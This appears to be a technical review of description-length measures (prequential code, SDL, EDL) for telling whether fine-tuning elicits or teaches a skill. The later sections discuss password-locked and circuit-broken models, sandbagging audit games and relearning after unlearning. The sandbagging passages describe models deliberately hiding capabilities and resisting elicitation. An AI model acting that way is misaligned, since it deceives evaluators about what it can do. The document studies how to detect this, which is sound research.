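Training a new model for every value of $i$ would take a lot of computation, so researchers usually retrain at a few training-set sizes and use each model to encode the whole next block of labels. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) used prequential coding to encode the labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in 4,100 bits. That is 2.1% of the length of a code that treats all ten digits as equally likely. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) points out that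 prequential coding is only one way to send the data and the model together, so its length is an upper bound on the shortest possible length. The program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found are also upper bounds.

### Code length in probing

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising, which is why Hewitt and Liang used control tasks. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, addressed the same problem with code length. They trained a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's representations, once with real part-of-speech tags and once with Hewitt and Liang's random tag for each word. They retrained it on 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on.

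| Representation | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags took fewer bits in all ten.

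They also compared ELMo with a version that kept its word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. On a larger set of part-of-speech tags, the probe scored 97.8% on the trained first layer and 95.7% on the random one, but the code lengths were further apart, at 192,000 and 294,000 bits. For identifying types of phrase, the code lengths were 570,000 and 1,081,000 bits. Code length thus shows more clearly than accuracy that the trained layers made the tasks easier to learn.

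Voita and Titov subtracted the fully trained probe's loss from the code length to separate the bits due to learning from the bits due to labels that remain hard to predict. They interpreted the remainder as the bits needed to describe the model. Later measures differ mainly in what they subtract.

### What to subtract

Without any subtraction, the code keeps growing as long as some labels are unpredictable, so its length depends on the size of the dataset. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a task on strings of zeros and ones. The label indicates whether a fixed but unknown set of positions contains an odd number of ones. A learner that sees the strings can work out the positions by algebra. With strings of 100 digits, it needs 1 bit for almost every label until it has seen about 100 examples,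 and no bits after that. A second learner sees only a copy of each label that is wrong 10% of the time, so it needs 0.47 bits per label however many it sees. The second learner has the shorter code after 100 labels, at 47 bits to 100, but the longer one after 1,000 labels, at 469 bits to 100.

The same reversal occurred with ELMo. When Whitney and colleagues used 461 part-of-speech labels, the word vectors had the shortest code of the three layers. With 474,838 labels, the word vectors had the longest code and the first layer had the shortest.

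Their alternative, surplus description length (SDL), counts only the loss above a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(i)-\varepsilon\big)$$

where $L(i)$ is the expected loss on new examples after training on $i$ labels. Once the loss stays below the tolerance, further labels add nothing. In the string example, a tolerance of 0.5 bits makes the unreliable copy free and the strings cost about 50 bits. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the strings cost about 90 and the unreliable copy is infinitely expensive, because its loss never gets that low. If the labels run out before the loss reaches the tolerance, the researcher can report only a lower bound. This prevents a verdict based on too little data.

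Whitney and colleagues also propose ε sample complexity, the number of labels needed to reach a loss of ε rather than a given accuracy. On MNIST with ε set to 0.1, a probe needed 3,395 labels when it used the representation of a network pretrained on small photographs, and 31,936 when it used raw pixels. The corresponding SDLs were 261 and 1,837 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

SDL requires enough data to reach the tolerance, which a researcher with a few dozen labels may not have. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the loss that the final model actually achieves on held-out examples, $L_{\text{test}}$. This gives the excess description length:

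$$\text{EDL}=L_{\text{preq}}-N\,L_{\text{test}}$$

The amount a model learned from the labels, in bits, is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses a similar area to estimate the final model's description length.

Consider two fine-tuned models that both end with a test loss of 0.2 bits. One has trained on eight labels, which cost 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and then five times 0.2 bits:

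$$\text{EDL}=(1.0+0.6+0.4+5\times 0.2)-8\times 0.2=3.0-1.6=1.4\ \text{bits}$$

The other has trained on 64 labels, and their cost fell evenly from 1.0 to 0.2 bits, for an average of 0.6:

$$\text{EDL}=64\times 0.6-64\times 0.2=38.4-12.8=25.6\ \text{bits}$$

The second model used eight times as many labels but has 18 times the EDL. EDL also corrects for redundant labels. If the first model had trained on 64 labels, with the extra 56 taking 0.2 bits each to encode, its EDL would still be 1.4.

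Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL is zero or positive if no training step makes the model worse on new examples on average. They also state that EDL converges to SDL with unlimited data. Here they define SDL by subtracting the lowest loss the type of model can achieve. But their proof only shows that the difference *per label* goes to zero. If the loss above that minimum shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, as it does on some learning curves, EDL stays at about half of SDL however large the dataset is.

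### The proposed signatures

Donoway and colleagues treat a small total EDL as one sign of elicitation. They also look at how EDL per label changes as the training set grows. Under elicitation it should fall steadily, because almost all of the EDL comes from the first few labels. Under teaching it may first rise, because the model needs many examples before it can generalise. The table applies this to the two models above, assuming that each passes through its labels once and that its loss stays at 0.2 after reaching that level.

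| Labels | 1 | 3 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL per label, fast model | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| EDL per label, slow model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

From 8 to 64 labels, EDL per label falls for the fast model and rises for the slow one, as predicted. The contrast disappears outside that range, because the fast model's EDL per label also rises slightly between one and three labels, and the slow model's also falls after 64. The numbers of labels a researcher tests can therefore determine which trend appears.

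Donoway and colleagues explain the signatures with several simplified models of learning. In the simplest, each label is a fair coin toss. Every label takes 1 bit to encode during training and new labels still take 1 bit afterwards, so the EDL is zero no matter how long training lasts, provided the model doesn't become overconfident. If it memorises 64 of these labels over many passes, its test loss might rise to 1.5 bits per label. Encoding the labels on the first pass took 64 bits, so the EDL would be $64-96=-32$. A negative EDL is therefore a sign that training has gone on too long.

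Another model explains why EDL per label might rise. A task consists of $K$ separate concepts, and each example involves one of them at random. The first example of a concept teaches it completely, which reduces the cost of later examples of that concept by $\Delta$ bits. The expected EDL after $N$ labels is approximately

$$\text{EDL}\approx K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\frac{N}{K}\right)e^{-N/K}\right]$$

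With 50 concepts worth 1 bit each, this gives 0.9 bits after 10 labels, 27 after 90 and almost all 50 after 500. EDL per label rises from 0.09 to a peak of 0.30 at about 90 labels, then falls to 0.10. Early on, each new concept helps with only one test question in 50, so the final model is hardly better than the starting one. Later, most examples involve concepts the model has already learned.

According to the formula from Donoway and colleagues, growth in EDL accelerates only up to 50 labels, when the model has seen 63% of the concepts. They state that it accelerates until the model has seen nearly every concept, which would take about 200 labels here. Per-label EDL peaks when the model has seen 83% of the concepts, so the peak is not a reliable sign that the model has covered the whole task.

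Learning the answer format can distort both signatures. Suppose that each answer initially takes 4 bits to encode, 3 of them because the model doesn't know to reply with a single "yes" or "no". It learns the format from one example. The remaining 1 bit, for choosing the right answer, doesn't fall until the model has seen 50 labels, and then falls evenly to 0.2 bits over the next 50. EDL is 3 bits both after one label and after 50, so per-label EDL drops from 3 to 0.06. By 100 labels, per-label EDL has risen to 0.63. A researcher who stopped at 50 would see a small, steadily falling per-label EDL and might conclude that the labels had elicited the skill, although the model was still guessing. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

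### The experiments

Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. TinyStories-1B was presumably pretrained on the TinyStories collection of simple children's stories, which would have taught it little mathematics. With more data, EDL per token fell steadily under elicitation but rose at first under teaching. They describe this pattern as robust across models and tasks.

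*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives a fuller account of this kind of experiment. Its abstract and lay summary add reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions to the list of tasks. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach much of its best performance. Teaching required orders of magnitude more information for comparable performance. The abstract reports that EDL predicts when training a small number of added parameters will work less well than training the whole model. According to the preview, this shortfall begins at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching.

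In a control experiment, the researchers randomly permuted the labels, so each input probably had the wrong one. EDL fell almost to zero. Permuting keeps the inputs, the amount of training and the proportion of each label the same, so none of these can account for much of the EDL with real labels. However, the control does not rule out shortcuts, such as favoring long answers when those are usually correct, because permuting the labels destroys these patterns too.

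In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operators, and then measured the EDL of fine-tuning on the target task. Prior teaching reduced the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the signature from that of teaching to that of elicitation. This was an intervention on what the model knew, whereas most evidence about label efficiency comes from comparing models that differ in many ways.

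But the abstract and the preview don't report what happens after an equal amount of training on something else. Practice in multiplication also makes a model more familiar with numbers, with short exact answers and perhaps with the layout of the questions. Liu and colleagues' warm-up reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of 8 to 32 without teaching the agents the data-analysis tasks themselves. Training a model first on the same number of examples of addition or number copying would help show how much of the reduction after multiplication practice came from knowing how to multiply.

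The intervention is also evidence only that a model with the skill has a low EDL. To infer from a low EDL that a model had the skill, an evaluator needs to know how often models without it have a low EDL too. According to the lay summary, the patterns "reliably distinguish" elicitation from teaching, but neither the summary nor the abstract gives an error rate or explains how the researchers decided which skills each model had at the outset.

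### The same model with different totals

EDL depends on the training procedure. In the eight-label example, the model updated after every label. If all eight labels had been in one batch, the starting model would have encoded them all at about 1 bit each. If later passes still brought the test loss down to 0.2, the EDL would be 6.4 bits instead of 1.4. With 64 labels and a learning rate so low that the loss barely moved during the first pass, the EDL could approach 51 bits, even if the model already had the skill.

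This happens because Donoway and colleagues count the bits for each label during the first pass of a single training run, but measure the test loss after all passes, so slow optimisation counts as information. Voita and Titov retrained their probe at each training-set size until its performance stopped improving, which mostly avoids the problem but requires more runs. Donoway and colleagues consider it an advantage that the measure depends on the training algorithm, since some procedures do extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise keeping the procedure fixed in comparisons. Even then, a learning rate that suits one model may be too low for another.

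Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the prequential code must contain a description of the trained network, since the receiver ends up with that network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this claim, with an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. The bound is relative to the weights that the training algorithm tends to produce from the same inputs, so it too would change with the algorithm.

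With few labels, chance also has a large effect on EDL. If the model gives one correct label a probability of 5%, that label takes 4.3 bits to encode, three times the total EDL in the eight-label example. Any error in the test loss is multiplied by the number of labels, so an error of 0.03 bits shifts the EDL for 64 labels by 1.9 bits. EDL from a few dozen labels should therefore be averaged over many random draws, with the test loss measured on a large test set.

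Another difficulty is that the amount subtracted differs from model to model. The learner with the unreliable copy in Whitney and colleagues' example has an EDL of zero because it never improves. A model that already performs perfectly also has an EDL of zero, as does one that has learned nothing from random labels. A low EDL is therefore evidence of elicitation only if performance also improved substantially, and EDLs are comparable only between models with similar final losses. The two worked examples can be compared because both end at a loss of 0.2 bits.

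### Why a baseline is still necessary

Donoway and colleagues caution that EDL measures improvement in prediction, not knowledge or understanding. The improvement may come from a shortcut or from a simple rule that the model has just learned. Their own model of separate concepts shows the second case when $K=1$. The first label takes $\Delta$ more bits to encode than each later one, and the model predicts perfectly well from the second label on. Total EDL is $\Delta$ bits, so EDL per label is $\Delta/N$, which falls from the start. This looks like elicitation, even though the model has learned the concept from scratch. With up to about five concepts, EDL per label peaks before 10 labels, so an experiment that begins at 10 would miss the rise.

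Many gradual learning curves look like elicitation too. Suppose the loss above the floor follows the power law $bN^{-c}$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. For reasonably large N,

$$\frac{\text{EDL}}{N}\approx\frac{c}{1-c}\,bN^{-c}$$

which falls as N grows. A network with random weights can have a curve of this kind while learning everything from the labels. An initial rise in EDL per label mainly shows that the loss fell slowly at first and faster later.

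More prior learning can even produce that shape. In the formula from *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, a larger pre-learned data size $D_l$ lengthens the flat start of the learning curve. If $\beta=1$, EDL per label rises until N is about 2.2 times $D_l$, so a better prepared model would show the signature of teaching for longer. The formula may not fit the tasks in *Bits That Count*, but it shows that the signature depends on an assumption about the shape of learning curves.

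A small total is also ambiguous. Imagine a learner that starts with a list of rules, gives each a weight $P(h)$, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every label. Compared with someone who knew the right rule from the beginning, it pays at most

$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(h)}$$

extra bits in total, where $P(h)$ is the weight it gave the right rule. The program described earlier, which labelled medical texts using one of 30 rules about features such as length, would therefore pay at most 4.9 bits if one of those rules was right. This holds for any number of labels. The few bits reflect the program's inductive bias, not knowledge of medicine.

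Researchers therefore also need to measure EDL for a baseline, using the same labels, a well-tuned procedure for each network and a similar final loss. Voita and Titov made this kind of comparison with random layers, using code length. For an ideal Bayesian learner with enough labels, each bit saved relative to the baseline means that the right rule started with twice the weight, so saving 10 bits means it started with about 1,000 times the weight. If the baseline is an untrained network, that factor includes everything pretraining contributed, so a model pretrained without the relevant data would again be a more informative baseline.

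## Tests on models whose hidden abilities are known

A baseline can uncover another explanation for a fast learning curve, but it doesn't measure how often the argument from few labels gives the wrong answer. To measure that, researchers need models whose abilities they already know, and they usually don't know the abilities of ordinary pretrained models. If they conclude that such a model already had a skill because it learned the task from 32 labels, that may be a false positive, and if they conclude that it lacked the skill because it was still inaccurate after 32 labels, that may be a false negative. Researchers need both error rates to use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is that a model with a given learning curve already had the skill. The earlier comparison of easy and hard tasks had to use invented values for these rates.

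Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model an ability and then hiding it. They can measure the ability by switching it on, then test whether training on N labels brings it out. Donoway and colleagues also controlled what their models knew by teaching them a skill beforehand, but they did not hide the skill.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues started with a capable model, such as a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model for programming, and a much weaker one, usually Pythia-1B. They trained the capable model on strong answers when a password came before and after the problem, and on the weak model's answers when the password was missing or wrong. The resulting password-locked model solves problems well with the password and imitates the weak model without it.

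They built such models for programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU. Without using the password, they then fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations (problems paired with good answers) and tested them on new problems. A locked model's accuracy with the password shows how much ability there is to recover, a figure that isn't available for ordinary models.

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full written answer is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for MMLU, which may explain part of the difference.

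A lack of information in the labels probably does not explain why MMLU took so many. Suppose a locked model gives the right option a probability of 60% in its strong mode and 30% in its weak mode. Each correct label then doubles the odds that the task calls for the strong mode, so ten labels raise them about a thousandfold. An ideal learner would need only about ten labels to choose between the modes. Fine-tuning on MMLU needed far more, even though the model already had the ability.

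Training on a single demonstration also meant showing it to the model hundreds of times. When Greenblatt and colleagues used fewer than 256 demonstrations, they repeated them until the model had seen 256, 512 or 1,024 examples in total. They chose whichever of these three totals gave the highest accuracy on the test problems, and Perez and colleagues would count the answers to those problems as hidden labels.

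The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models became more accurate than Llama-7B but often remained far less accurate than they were with the password. Adding more of them did not close the gap. An evaluator without the password could easily have mistaken this plateau for the limit of the models' ability.

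When the task was explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning on good demonstrations still left a large gap. The gap mostly closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate. So fine-tuning on correct answers can fail to bring out all of an ability that a model has, if the model cannot easily reproduce answers of that kind.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject usually restored the ability in others. For example, training on algebra problems restored performance in geometry, even when each subject had its own password. On MMLU, recovery varied by subject. Recovery across subjects as different as biology and law is good evidence that the answers were already in the model.

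In one check, fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks, which was surprising because these answers were no better than what the locked model already produced. Fine-tuning can apparently weaken the lock even without good answers to learn from. The effect was too small to explain the main results.

### The missing control

Greenblatt and colleagues do not report training a matched model without the ability on the same demonstrations. Their curves therefore provide some evidence about false negatives but almost none about false positives.

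The closest thing to a control is the weak model, Pythia-1B. It was fine-tuned on strong answers to a tenth of the problems, about 380 in programming and 1,250 in mathematics, so that it would attempt the tasks. It remained very bad at mathematics, while a few demonstrations were enough for the locked model. Those few demonstrations therefore probably didn't teach the locked model mathematics. But Pythia-1B has about a seventh as many parameters as the locked model and different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden ability.

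A proper control would take little compute in one of the smaller experiments, which trained networks with 18 million parameters to apply sequences of functions to four digits. The weak version of the task left the digits unchanged for 16 of the 32 functions, and the control would be a network that had learned only this version. If each demonstration used two functions drawn at random, all 16 missing functions would appear at least once after about 54 demonstrations on average. A locked network that recovered fully after ten demonstrations would therefore be relying on what it had already learned. If it needed several hundred, only the control could show whether the hidden ability had helped.

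### Abilities that are harder to bring out

The same small experiment shows that the number of labels needed to recover an ability depends on how it is hidden. Some networks learned the strong behaviour first and were then fine-tuned to hide it. Others learned both behaviours from the start, and the password determined which one they produced. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same extent. In the first group, more fine-tuning to hide the behaviour also made recovery harder. All of these networks had the ability, so a fourfold difference in the number of labels needed to reach a threshold need not mean that one model had more skill than another.

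In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues hid an ability another way, by applying circuit breaking to password-locked models. This trains the model's internal representations, as well as its outputs, to differ when the password is absent (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026). Hofstätter and colleagues found that circuit-broken models resisted elicitation better than ordinary password-locked ones. Prompting still brought out the ability in both on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning brought it out in the circuit-broken model.

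Testing without fine-tuning can therefore miss a skill the model already has. Greenblatt and colleagues put up to ten solved mathematics problems in the prompt without improving accuracy, whereas fine-tuning on a single demonstration could improve it. The only prompt changes that helped included something very close to the password.

The type of training can also cause false negatives. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden programming ability without any demonstrations. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, because the model rarely produced a correct solution for the training to reward. An evaluator who used only reinforcement learning would have underestimated the model's mathematical ability, which a few demonstrations could bring out.

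### Relearning a suppressed skill

Researchers can also suppress a skill that a model has and measure how quickly the model relearns it. The idea is older than machine learning. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it, an effect called savings.

Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to remove particular data or skills from trained models, use relearning speed to test whether the removal worked. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) argues that if a network quickly regains its accuracy on the removed data, its weights probably still contain information about them. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an index that divides the relearning time by the time needed by a model retrained without the data. A value near 1 indicates successful removal, and a much lower value means that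 information remains. The index is the inverse of the ratio of labels to threshold, but it measures training time instead of labels. The retrained model is the strongest of the controls ranked earlier because it never had the relevant data.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with arithmetic in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one network on English text and all four arithmetic operations. They trained a second network, which they call the oracle, on English text, addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division. They then trained the first network to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities until the two behaved almost identically. A third network, starting from random weights, also learned to reproduce the oracle's outputs.

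All three networks now gave nearly the same answers, but only the first had ever learned to multiply and divide. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on multiplication and division for 500 steps, the first network learned much faster than the other two, which learned at similar speeds. The result was the same for Korean in models with 100 million parameters. This strongly supports the basic idea behind the argument from few labels, because relearning speed revealed a difference in what the models had learned that their outputs did not show.

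The arithmetic comparison is cleaner than the Korean one because the extra English text made the oracle's training as long as the first network's. In the Korean experiment, the original model trained on 2 billion tokens and the oracle on 1 billion, so some of the difference could come from longer training. Both sets of curves are plotted against training steps, each on a batch of examples, so they don't show what would happen with a few dozen labels.

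Lee and colleagues also suppressed the skills with standard unlearning methods. One method left accuracy at 80% on addition and subtraction but only 1.3% on multiplication and division. The network still relearned the missing operations quickly. A network that started from random weights and learned to copy the suppressed network's outputs then relearned those operations much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle.

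Another experiment added noise to the weights of a suppressed network, then trained it to behave as it had before the noise. The network relearned the suppressed skill gradually more slowly as the amount of noise increased. The curves do not show at what point the skill is gone, or whether a network that relearns quickly has kept the whole skill or only parts of it.

Testing isolated facts helps with this last problem. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) fine-tuned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of events, accuracy recovered to more than 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. This is the strongest form of the argument from few labels. The percentage overstates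 how much knowledge survived, because it includes correct guesses. On a four-option test where the original model scores 60%, guessing alone would count as 42% recovery.

### When a known ability leaves a weak trace

A model can also lose a skill through ordinary training, without anyone trying to hide it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated children adopted from abroad, who often lose their first language, by training speech-recognition models on one language and then switching abruptly to another. After 4,000 updates on French, a model first trained on German predicted German from speech with only 25.9% accuracy, close to the 25.4% it would have scored with scrambled audio.

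The models relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never trained on it. They also outperformed models whose first language was a related one, so the advantage was partly specific to the lost language. The advantage largely disappeared when Plantinga and colleagues replaced the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. The higher layers retained almost no trace of the language.

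If 14% faster means 14% fewer updates, the control needs only about 1.16 times as much training. With a few dozen labels and ordinary variation between runs, a researcher could easily miss this difference. Missing it might not be a false negative, because what remained was closer to a good representation of speech sounds than to knowledge of German.

A model that once had a skill can relearn it more slowly than a model that never had it learns it. *UNO* (2025) removed one class of images from image-generating models and then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of that class for 50 updates. Compared with a model retrained without the class, the models regained less of it when the images were handwritten digits, but more when they were photographs of celebrities. The digit models could hardly have had less knowledge of the class than a model never trained on it, so the removal must have made them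 harder to train on that class. These results come from a single run, but they are enough to show that relearning speed depends on more than how much knowledge is left.

### Fast curves without the skill

False positives are harder to measure, because this requires models that definitely lack the skill but are otherwise well prepared to learn it. In the speech experiments, a model trained on German reached 80% accuracy in French with 30% fewer updates than a previously untrained model that started with French. The German model had never trained on French, so its advantage came from general features of speech, but comparing it only with an untrained baseline would suggest that it already knew some French. This advantage in a new language was larger than the 14% advantage in relearning a lost one, where the comparison model had also trained on speech.

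*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) varied how relevant a network's pretraining was to the test. Fine-tuning revived a strongly relevant ability within 100 to 1,000 iterations, while a network with only a weakly relevant ability needed about 3,000. An evaluator who counted anything under 5,000 iterations as fast would conclude that both networks already had the skill. A cutoff of 1,000 would separate them, but the evaluator would have to test both networks to know to choose it.

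In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without a deliberately hidden ability. Sandbagging means concealing what a model can do. One team prepared five models, two of which were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The other three were benign, though the team could give them distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the models had been trained.

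In this game, fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored both sandbagging models to full performance, but it was much less effective at showing that a model was sandbagging. It sometimes improved the benign models too, and the second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

The benign models that improved were false positives for sandbagging, but not necessarily for latent competence, because "benign" meant only that nobody had trained them to underperform. The demonstration could have brought out an ability they already had, in which case the argument from few labels would have been correct, or it could have taught them something new. The game was not designed to distinguish the two.

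The game also produced false negatives when the demonstrations came from the wrong task. Fine-tuning on tests where a model was not sandbagging did not restore its performance on the tests where it was. Greenblatt and colleagues got a similar result when they trained on subjects they had left out of the locking data. So when a model doesn't improve after fine-tuning on a related task, that is poor evidence that it lacks the ability.

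Taylor and colleagues caution that their ten models, five of them from an easier trial game, are too few to estimate error rates. The two sandbagging models in the main game were not fully independent, because both came from the same base model. Even if they had been, recovering both would leave a 95% upper confidence bound of 78% on the miss rate.

### Do artificially hidden abilities resemble natural ones?

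Password-locked models are in some ways an easy case. The model has already practised giving good answers to the same kind of problem and only has to learn to give them without the password. Greenblatt and colleagues call such behaviour salient, meaning that it can easily be brought out by fine-tuning. They consider their results less informative about models that underperform by accident than about models that do so on purpose. An ability that exists only as separate parts, like the two facts in the marzipan example, could need many more labels. The false negative rate measured on password-locked models would then underestimate the rate for natural abilities of this kind.

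In other ways, artificial hiding makes an ability harder to find. An ordinary pretrained model has not been trained to give bad answers, so fine-tuning does not have to undo that habit. The models that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned needed only four updates to start answering questions about facts they had memorised. Circuit breaking hides an ability more thoroughly than a password does, because it alters the representations that fine-tuning would otherwise use. Few natural abilities are likely to be hidden that thoroughly.

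Models that sandbag strategically could differ from both. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such a model might be easier to detect if it reasons about its strategy, or harder if it adapts to resist elicitation. Their password-locked models couldn't show either effect because the researchers had trained them directly to underperform.

Greenblatt and colleagues propose hiding abilities that are closer to natural ones. The hidden ability could be a good behaviour that the original model produces only occasionally, or one that emerges from combining several simpler behaviours, without ever training the model on the combination. Each of these models would still need a counterpart that never had the ability, trained on the same demonstrations. Reliable error rates would also take many such pairs. Even if the test made no mistakes, it would take 59 independent models with the ability to show with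 95% confidence that the false negative rate is below 5%, and another 59 without it to show the same for the false positive rate.
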